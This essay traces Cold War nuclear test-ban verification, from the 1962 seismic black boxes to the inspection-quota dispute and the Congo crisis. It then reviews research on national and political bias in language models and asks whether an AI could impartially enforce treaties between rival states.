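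The Soviet Union had also seen the other members bypass its veto. When Laos complained of North Vietnamese aggression in September 1959, the Security Council's majority decided to send a subcommittee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia. The Soviet delegate voted against, but the majority ruled that the question was procedural, so the veto did not apply. According to the Security Council record, he had objected that most members preferred to disregard the Geneva agreements. Those agreements already provided a commission for Laos, with Poland as a member, though it had stopped meeting the year before.

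However, an executive that cannot act can still favor one side. A veto protects a bloc from the executive but not from a rival bloc. If nobody can send inspectors, whoever is cheating benefits, as North Vietnam did in Laos. The Soviet Union could accept this more easily than the United States could, because it could learn much of what an inspector in Nevada might have found from American newspapers and congressional hearings. Western governments had no such source in Siberia. They also feared knowing about a Soviet violation they could not prove, and then having to denounce the treaty on evidence they could not publish.

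A veto on punishment does less damage than a veto on investigation. When a council can investigate but can't agree on what to do, each government still has the facts and can act by itself, for example by leaving the treaty. Without an investigation, each has only its own suspicions. The negotiators on Laos got this about right when they required a majority for inquiries and unanimity for recommendations, though the rule was of little use to inspectors whom the Pathet Lao would not let through.

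The three governments finally agreed to a test ban without a joint executive. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 has no Administrator, council or inspectors. Each party monitors the others with its own instruments, and can withdraw at three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests unless their debris crosses a border. The organisation would have needed its inspectors for underground tests, because national instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes.

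## The case for a machine enforcer, and the objection that its designers decide

The Moscow treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on who should investigate suspicious tremors. Before giving up, they spent several months trying to have machines do more of the monitoring. AI has revived the idea that rival states might trust a machine to carry out an agreement between them even if they cannot trust any person to do it.

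Policing an agreement means detecting what happened, judging whether it broke the agreement, and acting against whoever broke it. The first two steps are verification, and the third is enforcement. A speed camera can do nearly all of this by itself, because the rule is a single number and a state collects the fine. Between rival states, machines have done much of the detecting but very little of the judging, and no known treaty lets a machine punish anyone.

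### The black boxes of 1962

In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed automatic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", inside the nuclear powers' territory to record earth tremors. They were attending a London meeting of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons in private. According to Jacobson and Stein, the six expected the stations to produce so much objective data that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". British Pugwash (2025) credits American and Soviet scientists with the idea, but at the time Khrushchev attributed it to English scientists and Kennedy to Soviet ones.

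*Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, explains that each box would have been a large underground vault. The commission's staff would seal it, leave it to record, and visit occasionally. The Soviet government was willing to let foreigners help deliver and replace the boxes if Soviet personnel and aircraft took part.

The boxes addressed both sides' suspicions. The Soviet Union feared spying, and a seismograph in a vault records only tremors, while a foreign technician living in Siberia might notice an airfield. The West, which had doubted any instrument that Soviet technicians operated, could check whether anyone had broken the seal.

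The Soviet Union officially took up the proposal on 3 December and named three sites a week later, near Yakutsk, Kokchetav and Badaibo. It argued at first that the boxes would make foreign inspections unnecessary, while the British and Americans thought the boxes would only reduce the number of inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already told the House of Commons that sealed instruments "would not in themselves dispose of the need for verification", according to Hansard (1962). Kennedy wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the machines' data "would still leave doubt as to the cause" in some cases.

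FAS reported figures on that doubt from witnesses at congressional hearings in March 1963. The Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. Instruments run by individual countries could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes and gave some evidence that another 75 were. Based on the instrument readings, the remaining 75 could have been explosions. The witnesses estimated that black boxes would improve identification by between 15 and 60 per cent. If that means the boxes would have settled that share of the doubtful cases, between 30 and 64 tremors a year would still have been unidentified.

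In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, Khrushchev conceded two or three inspections a year, if the inspectors carried no cameras and flew in Soviet aircraft with screened windows. In January, according to a note published with Kennedy's reply, he also agreed to move two of the three automatic stations.

In private talks in Washington and New York that month, each side listed the ordinary seismic stations it could contribute, 76 in the United States and 73 in the Soviet Union, and they agreed on sites for three black boxes in each country. But the Americans had asked for boxes in ten areas of the Soviet Union and would not go below seven. They also wanted eight to ten inspections a year, and reduced this to seven in February. The Soviet side stayed at three boxes and three inspections.

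### Seven inspections or three

Khrushchev believed he had already met the American demand. In October Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, that Washington could probably lower its demand if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections. Soviet officials also claimed that Dean had mentioned two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By February a Soviet minister was saying in Geneva that Dean had also accepted three stations. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) addresses this charge. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three inspections on this understanding, and could not go back to ask for more.

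The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that the difference between three and seven inspections a year could not really matter to either country. William Foster, who led the American side in the talks, disagreed. He said a government would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year to deter cheating then. With a quota of three, that could leave only one for most of the year.

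If 30 tremors remained doubtful and inspectors chose among them at random, each tremor would have a 10 per cent chance of being inspected with three inspections and a 23 per cent chance with seven. With 64 doubtful tremors, the chances would be about 5 and 11 per cent. Inspectors would have used intelligence reports to choose better than chance, but American scientists admitted that they could not estimate how likely a team was to find proof even in the right place. Seven inspections would have deterred a cheat somewhat better than three, but neither number would have come close to guaranteeing detection.

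Senator Thomas Dodd wanted something much closer to certainty. In a letter that FAS reprinted, he complained that the administration promised only a "probability" of detecting a whole series of secret tests. No improvement in the seismograph boxes could have settled this argument, because it was about how much risk a country should accept.

The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The Americans wanted to settle who would choose the tremor to investigate, who would be on the inspection team and how large an area it could search. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss these details until the West accepted their number of inspections. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Foster replies that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block an inspection.

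By April the Americans had changed their minds about who should inspect. Under their new plan, the rival nuclear side would choose which tremor to inspect, lead the team and supply more than half of its technical staff. Jacobson and Stein describe this as a move from impartial to adversary inspection. The Americans now wanted machines for routine recording and openly partisan people for suspicious cases. They had come some way towards Khrushchev's view of neutral officials, though they still refused him a veto.

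Nobody proposed that the black boxes should decide whether a tremor was a bomb, or act on that decision. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the Soviet Union never consented to a control organisation that could take significant action against its wishes. Three seismographs in vaults could take no action, so Moscow's acceptance of them is weak evidence that it would have accepted a machine that could.

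### Detecting, judging and acting today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its detection network operates. Its instruments pick up tremors, underwater sound, radioactive material and air-pressure waves too low in pitch to hear. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reported that more than 280 of the planned stations existed by then, and that no cheat could be confident of hiding a test large enough to threaten American security.

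A data centre in Vienna processes the signals with far better machines than the negotiators had in 1963, but the treaty leaves the final judgment about what caused an event to the member governments. If the treaty came into force, sending inspectors would require 30 votes on a council of 51 states.

The great powers have come closest to automatic enforcement through a voting rule, without any machine. In 2015 the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under a nuclear agreement, on condition that they would return if a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach and the Council did not vote within 30 days to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because after a complaint a permanent member could use it to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Russia and China, unable to veto the return of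 sanctions, argued instead that the three countries had no right to start the procedure, and refused to recognise the result.

### What a machine could offer

People who want treaties on AI itself have a strong interest in better verification. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban AI systems far more capable than people, and it bases the treaty's stability on "the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Such verification raises the old difficulty of letting a rival's inspectors into places that hold secrets.

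A machine has some advantages over an inspector or a Secretary-General. It has no home ministry to return to and no second term to win. It also lacks the ties of judges who vote for their own states and arbitrators who lean towards whoever appointed them. Governments can test a machine in a way they could never test Hammarskjöld. They can give it a thousand imaginary disputes, swap the names of the two countries, and see whether any of the answers change. A person would soon notice the swap, but each dispute can go to a fresh copy of the program with no memory of the others.

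However, swapping names reveals only one kind of unfairness. A machine that closed every airport to both sides would pass the test, but in September 1960 it would have hurt Lumumba more than Kasavubu.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, concentrate on secrecy. They propose using an AI model where two parties who distrust each other would otherwise need a trusted go-between. Their simplest example is two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires agree on a model, the exact question and the two answers it may give. Each types in a figure, the model returns "first" or "second", and the system erases everything else.

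Cryptographers can already solve the millionaires' problem without AI. Shumailov and colleagues focus on questions too messy for cryptography, such as whether a company handles its customers' data carelessly. A regulator and the company would agree on the question, and the model would read the company's code and databases and output only "yes" or "no". An arms inspection could work similarly. The model would retain nothing afterwards, which would address the Soviet Union's fear of what a foreigner would remember after leaving Siberia.

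The model's lack of memory is also meant to make it fair. Shumailov and colleagues write that it "can't discriminate the user based on prior interactions", so an insult like Khrushchev's to Hammarskjöld could not affect how it later treated the government responsible. But it also could not follow its own precedents unless somebody gave it a record of them, and precedent was one of the better restraints on Hammarskjöld's discretion.

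Enough one-word answers can also reveal a secret. If a country were divided into a million squares, a state could find the one containing a missile base with twenty questions, each asking whether the base lies in one half of the remaining squares. States would therefore have to ration questions, much as the negotiators of 1963 tried to ration inspections.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, whose security rests on mathematical proofs. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. It recognised only 14 per cent of the correct solutions. A model with the same error rate in checking treaty compliance would wrongly flag most compliant states. Models have improved enormously since then, but it is still relevant that Gemini did better when it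 wrote a short program to check the colours. If a rule is that exact, an ordinary program can apply it and anyone can inspect the program. States would need AI's judgment mainly for loose rules, the kind that left Hammarskjöld his discretion.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops the proposal further. The model would run on protected hardware that produces tamper-resistant evidence of the computation for several parties to check. This evidence would help a government confirm that the agreed model had answered the agreed question, though the answer could still be wrong.

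*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. It argues that past institutions have been unstable partly because people age and die. An AI system need not grow old, and exact copies can preserve its instructions.

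An unchanging machine could be attractive as a treaty's enforcer because it would spare governments the kind of surprise that Hammarskjöld gave Moscow. It would also preserve whatever bargain its makers had struck. Khrushchev complained in 1960 that the UN still reflected the world of 1945, even though people could reinterpret and amend its charter. A machine enforcer from 1945 might still be upholding the interests of 1945 today. Finnveden and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether anyone should want such stable institutions.

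### Who decides for the machine

When Khrushchev discussed an international army, he asked who would command it, and he would presumably have asked the same about a machine. The designer objection is that a machine is only as impartial as the people who specify, build, update and control it. They would influence its decisions by setting its rules, choosing its training data, changing it later, controlling the information it receives and being able to turn it off.

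Even a rule with one exact number can favour a side. In February 1960 the United States proposed to allow underground tests with a seismic magnitude below 4.75. A machine could have applied that limit identically in Nevada and Siberia. But according to Jacobson and Stein, by 1962 the Americans seemed to lead in small nuclear weapons and the Russians knew more about large ones. A limit that allowed small tests would have let the Americans keep improving the weapons they were better at, even if a machine enforced it impartially.

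Training data can favour a side when nobody intends it. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. To estimate the size of a Soviet explosion, American seismologists needed a formula linking it to the strength of the tremor, and they knew most about explosions in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets them through. The Nevada formula could therefore make a legal Soviet test look illegal. The American government corrected for this, but many seismologists thought it corrected too little, and during the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of likely violations. According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban also misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring to make seismic verification look fatally flawed. An AI model is trained on far more data than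 a seismic formula is based on, which makes an unintended bias like the one in the Nevada formula harder to find.

Whoever can change the system can change its decisions. In 1959 the Americans brought new measurements to Geneva suggesting that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had concluded the year before. The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, refused to reopen the question, saying that either side could go on producing "endless so-called new scientific data" to suit its purposes. The negotiators had by then agreed that any revision of the detection methods would need the consent of all three nuclear powers. That protected each of them from a hostile revision, but it also let any one of them keep a faulty system in place. If a majority could update the machine instead, a state in the minority would have to worry about every new version.

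The machine also depends on information that people control. In 1963 American experts believed that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavern might produce a signal 200 times weaker than normal, so that a 20-kiloton explosion would look roughly like one of 100 tons. The sealed box would record only a small, apparently harmless tremor, even if it worked perfectly. During the Congo crisis, a machine at UN headquarters would have received its information largely from Cordier's cables, and Cordier had already taken a side on the airports.

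Deciding who can turn the machine off raises the same voting problem as the three-man test-ban council. If any party can turn it off, each has a veto, and a powerful party will use it whenever the machine rules against them. If a majority controls the switch, it can do as it likes to the minority. If nobody can turn the machine off, nobody can stop it when it makes a terrible mistake. Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a neutral party run the computer, chosen because "all participants trust" it to be fair and impartial, but Khrushchev's complaint was that no such party existed. Protected hardware could stop the operator from secretly changing the model, but not from turning the machine off.

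A machine could still be less biased than a person, even though people design it. People also design laws, and a law can be fairer than a ruler's whims because its authors usually do not know who will come before the court. A machine's designers would be in a similar position if they fixed its rules early enough, but they would still know some things, such as which countries have large armies, which have many secrets and which already hold the territory they want.

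Copying a program makes its designers' choices matter more. Fifteen judges have different sympathies, some of which cancel out, but fifteen copies of one program will tend to make the same mistake, so asking all of them adds little. A bias in a widely used machine would affect every case of the relevant kind, always in the same direction, while an official's bias affects only the cases he handles.

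### The July mandate as a machine's instructions

Suppose that on 14 July 1960 the Security Council had given its Congo mandate to a machine instead of Hammarskjöld. The machine has troops and aircraft, and its instructions, taken from the resolution, are to help the Congolese government and consult it. Assume the machine has no sympathies, reports facts honestly and follows instructions perfectly.

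For seven weeks the machine has one government to consult. Then, on 5 September, Kasavubu and Lumumba dismiss each other. Kasavubu wants every airfield closed and Lumumba wants them open, so the machine cannot obey both, and its instructions do not define "the Government".

The machine's designers might have given it a definition. The table shows how five plausible definitions apply to the situation on 9 September, after both houses of Parliament had voted, and on 15 September, the day after Mobutu's coup.

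| Definition of "the Government" | Whom the machine obeys on 9 September | Whom it obeys on 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| The ministers the president appoints | Ileo | Ileo |
| The ministers Parliament supports | Lumumba | Lumumba |
| Whoever controls the capital | No clear answer | Mobutu |
| The president and prime minister who asked for help in July, acting together | Nobody | Nobody |
| Whoever the General Assembly has seated | Nobody until 22 November | Nobody until 22 November |

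A reasonable person could defend any of these definitions, and each is precise enough for a machine to apply without favouring anybody. But whoever chose the definition also chose between Ileo, Lumumba, Mobutu and doing nothing.

The Congo's own constitution would not give the machine a neutral or clear answer. The Belgian parliament wrote it in May 1960, so the answer would come from the country whose troops the UN had come to remove. Like Belgium's constitution, it gave the head of state power to dismiss the prime minister, but in Belgium the king by convention did not use that power against a government that parliament supported. If the designers told the machine to follow the text, it would obey Kasavubu, but if they told it to follow the Belgian practice, it would probably obey Lumumba.

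The Security Council might have chosen a definition fairly in July, when Kasavubu and Lumumba were still working together and few delegates could have predicted which of them a given rule would help. This is the best argument for writing precise rules early, and it applies equally to a human Secretary-General. But the Council would first have had to think of the question. It would also have needed rules for a disputed vote in Parliament, a prime minister under arrest and a colonel who dismissed everyone. The delegates had a single night, and precise wording might have kept them from agreeing.

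A more capable machine might not need a definition. It could read the mandate, the constitution and the history of similar disputes, and decide which government the Council would have wanted it to help. But the Council's members wanted different things, so the machine would have to weigh legality, democracy and public order against one another, as it had learned to do in training. Machines trained in Moscow and in California could both reason carefully and still support different prime ministers, as two honest officials might.

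The designers could instead program the machine to stop and refer the question to the Security Council whenever its instructions were unclear. But the airfields had to be either open or closed while a deadlocked Council argued, and either choice would have helped one of the two men. Someone would have to choose what the machine did while it waited, and that person would have made Cordier's decision in advance.

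## Do AI systems carry the leanings of those who build them?

Researchers can compare how machines trained in Moscow and California judge a dispute by asking both the same question. Most of these researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models lean towards some countries, occasionally by a lot, but a model's country of origin is only a rough guide to which way it leans.

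### Where a leaning can enter

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, producing what they call a base model. The model picks up the habits of that text, such as whether writers in a given language tend to call a raid an invasion or a security operation. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which people or other AI models rate its answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Two raters in Ohio and Hangzhou could honestly disagree about which answer on Taiwan is better. Some developers also write rules of conduct, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train their models to follow them.

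Governments also set political requirements for AI systems. Since August 2023, China has required chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was advertising Claude's political neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

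Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models with their finished chat versions to find out which stage of training matters most. They used seven pairs from American, French and Chinese companies, with every model small enough to run on a single graphics card. In each prompt, they described a clash between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had strayed over a border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles, also asked which had acted less justifiably, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

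The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China and other countries almost equally. The finished version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Alibaba built both on the same text, so the leaning seems to have come from post-training. Bladon and Bent admit that the base model might have had a leaning their questions did not reveal. They also cannot tell whether Alibaba intended this result or produced it by accident while training for something else.

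Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their makers' side. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. This could be chance, since seven coin tosses produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

### American, Chinese and Russian models

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, rather than asking for opinions. Each model wrote in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each description to the model that had written it and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

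American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. This split closely fits Khrushchev's idea of three codes of ethics. The comparison changes both the maker and the language, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they looked at each separately. Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini described progressive figures much more favorably than xAI's Grok did, and Baidu's model was closer to official Chinese views than Alibaba's.

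*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look less clear-cut. The study used 109 events from disputes among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, four models received a neutral summary and two national positions, without being told which country held which, and could choose either position, both or neither. The table gives their answers for the 14 events between the United States and China, with three attempts at each.

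| Model and maker's country | American position | Chinese position | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (United States) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (United States) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

The unexpected result came from GigaChat, which a Russian state-controlled bank developed. It favoured the American side against China, and did so against the Soviet Union 64 per cent of the time. This should not happen if developers simply passed on their country's view of history. One possible reason is that so much of the world's text is in English, though Salnikov and colleagues did not test that.

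Their percentages do not measure bias directly, because a fair judge would not split every dispute evenly. On the Opium War, for example, a fair judge would favor China over Britain. Bladon and Bent avoided this problem by swapping the countries in an invented story, so that neither side had the better case.

The largest comparison, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), sent 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and counted the refusals. When the nationalities of the two parties were swapped, the models were slightly more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side. This was as true of the American models as of the Chinese ones. The difference in refusal rates was under two percentage points, and the study measured willingness to help with a scheme, not judgments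 about who is right. But an experiment with nearly half a million responses should have detected national loyalty if it were strong and general.

### The language of the question

A model can also lean differently in different languages. Mistral, the French model in Bladon and Bent's study, disfavoured France at odds of about 4 to 1 in English and favoured it at about 1.6 to 1 in French. The English figure is shaky, because Mistral put only 9 per cent of its probability on the answers it was allowed to give. Asking in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China and two, including Qwen, away from it, a split that could easily be chance.

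Martorell and colleagues tested models in eight languages. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between languages. Individual models varied much more between languages, but one refused most in Hindi and another in a different language, so these differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

Neither the prompt's language nor the maker's country consistently has the larger effect, and the choice of model matters more than either. Average refusal rates in *PowerBench* ranged from about 1 per cent to 35 per cent across models, and Alibaba's and Baidu's models differ even though both companies work under the same government.

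Language would still cause trouble for a machine enforcer. Treaties often have several equally authentic texts (the UN Charter has five), and the machine might rule differently depending on which one it read. The evidence would also arrive in several languages. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that when information in different languages conflicted, both Eastern and Western models tended to favour information in Chinese and disfavour information in Russian. It also found some sign that models favour the main language of the place they come from. Moscow could fairly object to an enforcer that gave less weight to a report because it was in Russian.

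### Telling a model to be neutral

Telling a model not to take sides reduced its leaning in one study but not in another. Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, and its leaning (measured in log-odds) shrank by 56 per cent on one form of the question and 36 per cent on the other. When Salnikov and colleagues added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, GPT-4o mini chose the American position 83 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent without it.

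A one-line instruction can make a model strongly partisan, but a line asking it to be fair reduces its bias only partly, if at all. When Salnikov and colleagues told the four models to answer as a Chinese patriot, every one chose the Chinese position at least 92 per cent of the time.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias five weeks apart in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic's test gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), two Claude models scored 95 per cent for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66.

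Anthropic chose this measure, trains Claude towards the same goal and used Claude as the grader. It is mildly reassuring that two competitors still scored higher than Claude. Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, and *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic decided that such an answer does not count as fair treatment, and Llama 4's score depends partly on that decision.

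OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the company's own definition of bias and reports a 30 per cent reduction for GPT-5. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that OpenAI tested the model against its own Model Spec, and that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. It is therefore unclear how the 30 per cent reduction relates to the score of 89 that Anthropic gave GPT-5.

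Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which users judged the political slant of popular models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But both groups are American, and Anthropic's test also deals mainly with American politics. A model could treat both parties perfectly and still be unfair to another country, such as Pakistan.

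### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no definition or test will produce a truly neutral model. They define neutrality as favouring no political viewpoint over another. Moderation is itself a political position, they argue, and so is the belief in tolerance that makes people want neutrality. Saying nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intention behind it is hidden. They also give technical reasons, such as slanted training data and randomness in a model's output, which means a model that is balanced on average can still lean in a particular answer.

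"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and lists eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. A developer can make a system treat all users alike, match it to each user's politics, or publish its leanings. The eighth way is to keep many models with different leanings in use.

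Hammarskjöld thought "neutral action" was possible, but he meant only impartiality under common rules. Fisher and colleagues apply a stricter standard that rules out neutral action. By that standard, an official who upholds the UN Charter has already sided with those who favor it. Hammarskjöld could have accepted that and carried on, because the member states had all signed the Charter.

Their point about inaction is a more serious problem for his position, as the dispute over the Congo's airfields showed. Treating impartiality as a matter of degree is more useful here than his yes or no, because a government can then ask how partial a decision was and whether another course would have been less so.

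Most of the eight methods are useless to an enforcer. An enforcer that refuses to rule on whether a state has cheated, or that presents every reasonable view, leaves the state free to keep cheating. The method that fits is treating everyone alike, which Fisher and colleagues write as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). This means that the model M should give about the same answer to question x whether the user's details are K or L. For a treaty, K and L would instead be the names of the accused states, and the formula would describe impartiality in Hammarskjöld's sense. Researchers can test for this by swapping the names, though the test might miss a loyalty that someone had deliberately hidden.

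### Judging a breach

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on legal questions in *Poli-Bias*. With help from international lawyers, they wrote 61 descriptions of war crimes, aggression and similar violations. They gave seven American, European and Chinese models two versions of each description, with the guilty country and the victim swapped. The models had to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, and argue for each side. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the seven, scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unequally it treated the two countries.

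All seven models treated rivals such as Russia and Ukraine less evenly than friendly or fictional pairs of countries, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Much of the raw score was noise. On the rival pairs, rewording the first line of a prompt without changing the countries produced a score of about 2.5, and swapping the countries raised it to 3.8. The models' severity ratings changed even less. On a ten-point scale, swapping the countries moved the rating by 0.37 points for the rival and hostile pairs and by 0.22 for the others. But these were flagrant crimes, which the models usually rated 10 whoever committed them, so the ratings had little room to reveal a leaning.

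When Claude, acting as the grader, found favouritism between the United States and China, the favoured country was the United States 76 per cent of the time. In a smaller sample, the American share fell from 79 to 54 per cent when Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from Claude. Some of the apparent bias may therefore have come from Claude's grading.

The two Qwen models had a different problem, in that they sometimes disputed the facts of a story for one country but not for its rival. One accepted that Saudi Arabia had bombed an apartment building, but disputed the facts when the bomber was Yemen. The smaller model did this in 22 per cent of the rival pairs. The model may well have been right that one version was less plausible, and human inspectors also consider a country's record. But a treaty enforcer that disputed any surprising evidence would be dangerous, because states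 with good reputations would be best placed to cheat. Telling the models to accept the stated facts reduced the problem.

How much damage a leaning does depends on how clear the case is. Suppose that the leaning simply multiplies the odds, and take Qwen 2.5's 18 to 1 in China's favour. If the evidence on a Chinese breach is evenly balanced, the chance that the model finds a breach falls from 50 per cent to about 5. If the evidence would persuade an unbiased judge 99 times in 100, it falls only to about 84 per cent. When Bladon and Bent let Qwen write a sentence or two of reasoning before it answered, the odds dropped to about 2.3 to 1. With that leaning the two figures would be 30 and 98 per cent. (Reasoning is not a reliable cure, since it made Google's Gemma lean more strongly against China.)

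Nobody has shown that leanings combine with evidence in this way, but they probably do. A biased model could safely count missiles against a fixed limit. Using one to judge the unidentified tremors of 1963 would have been riskier, because governments wanted a judge for the cases that the instruments left in doubt.

Experiments with AI as a judge also suggest that a clear rule helps a model decide impartially. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that other researchers had already used in an experiment with 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to change the model's behavior through prompting but could not.

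Posner and Saran count GPT-4o's strict rule-following as a weakness, since experienced judges may have good reasons to bend a rule. Claude drafted their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), and suggested in it that a machine might suit cases where strict rule-following is desirable. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases. Arms control may be one, because a government that distrusts the judge would rather have the rules applied literally. But the experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was, not the defendant's country, so GPT-4o could disregard sympathy and still favour the United States.

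In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a test in which human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The human judges were inconsistent and made some errors, while the models made none. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. In that case, a losing state could not rely on checking the reasoning, its main protection against a biased official.

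A model can be consistent and still be biased. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. Using such a model would make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge hears the case. But if all the judges were too harsh on foreigners, the most accurate model by this measure would be too harsh on them too.

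Where the law leaves more room for judgment, instructions can change a model's verdict. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The political outlook assigned to a juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Two governments that had agreed on a model would therefore still have to agree on its instructions.

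## Can rival states build and check a machine that both trust?

The main reply to the designer objection is that rivals should design the machine together and each be free to inspect it, so neither has to rely on the other's engineers. Scientists have studied this problem longest in the case of a much simpler machine, an instrument that only has to detect whether a container holds a real nuclear warhead.

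### Measuring a secret

Past arms treaties limited missiles and bombers because inspectors had no reliable way to confirm that a state had dismantled its warheads, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. A state could hand over a dummy and keep the warhead. Inspectors could detect a dummy by measuring the radiation from plutonium and enriched uranium, but a full reading would also help a rival work out how the weapon is built.

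*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two fears about the instrument used to inspect a warhead. The host, which owns the warhead, fears that the instrument will leak the design. The inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch and will report whatever the host wants. Since the early 1990s, the standard proposal has been an information barrier, a closed box that takes the full reading but displays only "pass" or "fail".

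Both sides then have to trust the box. The inspector would like to take it apart after the measurement, but the host won't let it leave because it has contained secret information.

Britain and Norway began building such boxes together in 2007, in the first project of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain sending the inspectors. One of their devices tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapon material, and another measured the ratio between two kinds of plutonium. The two countries used parts anyone could buy and published the software and circuit diagrams.

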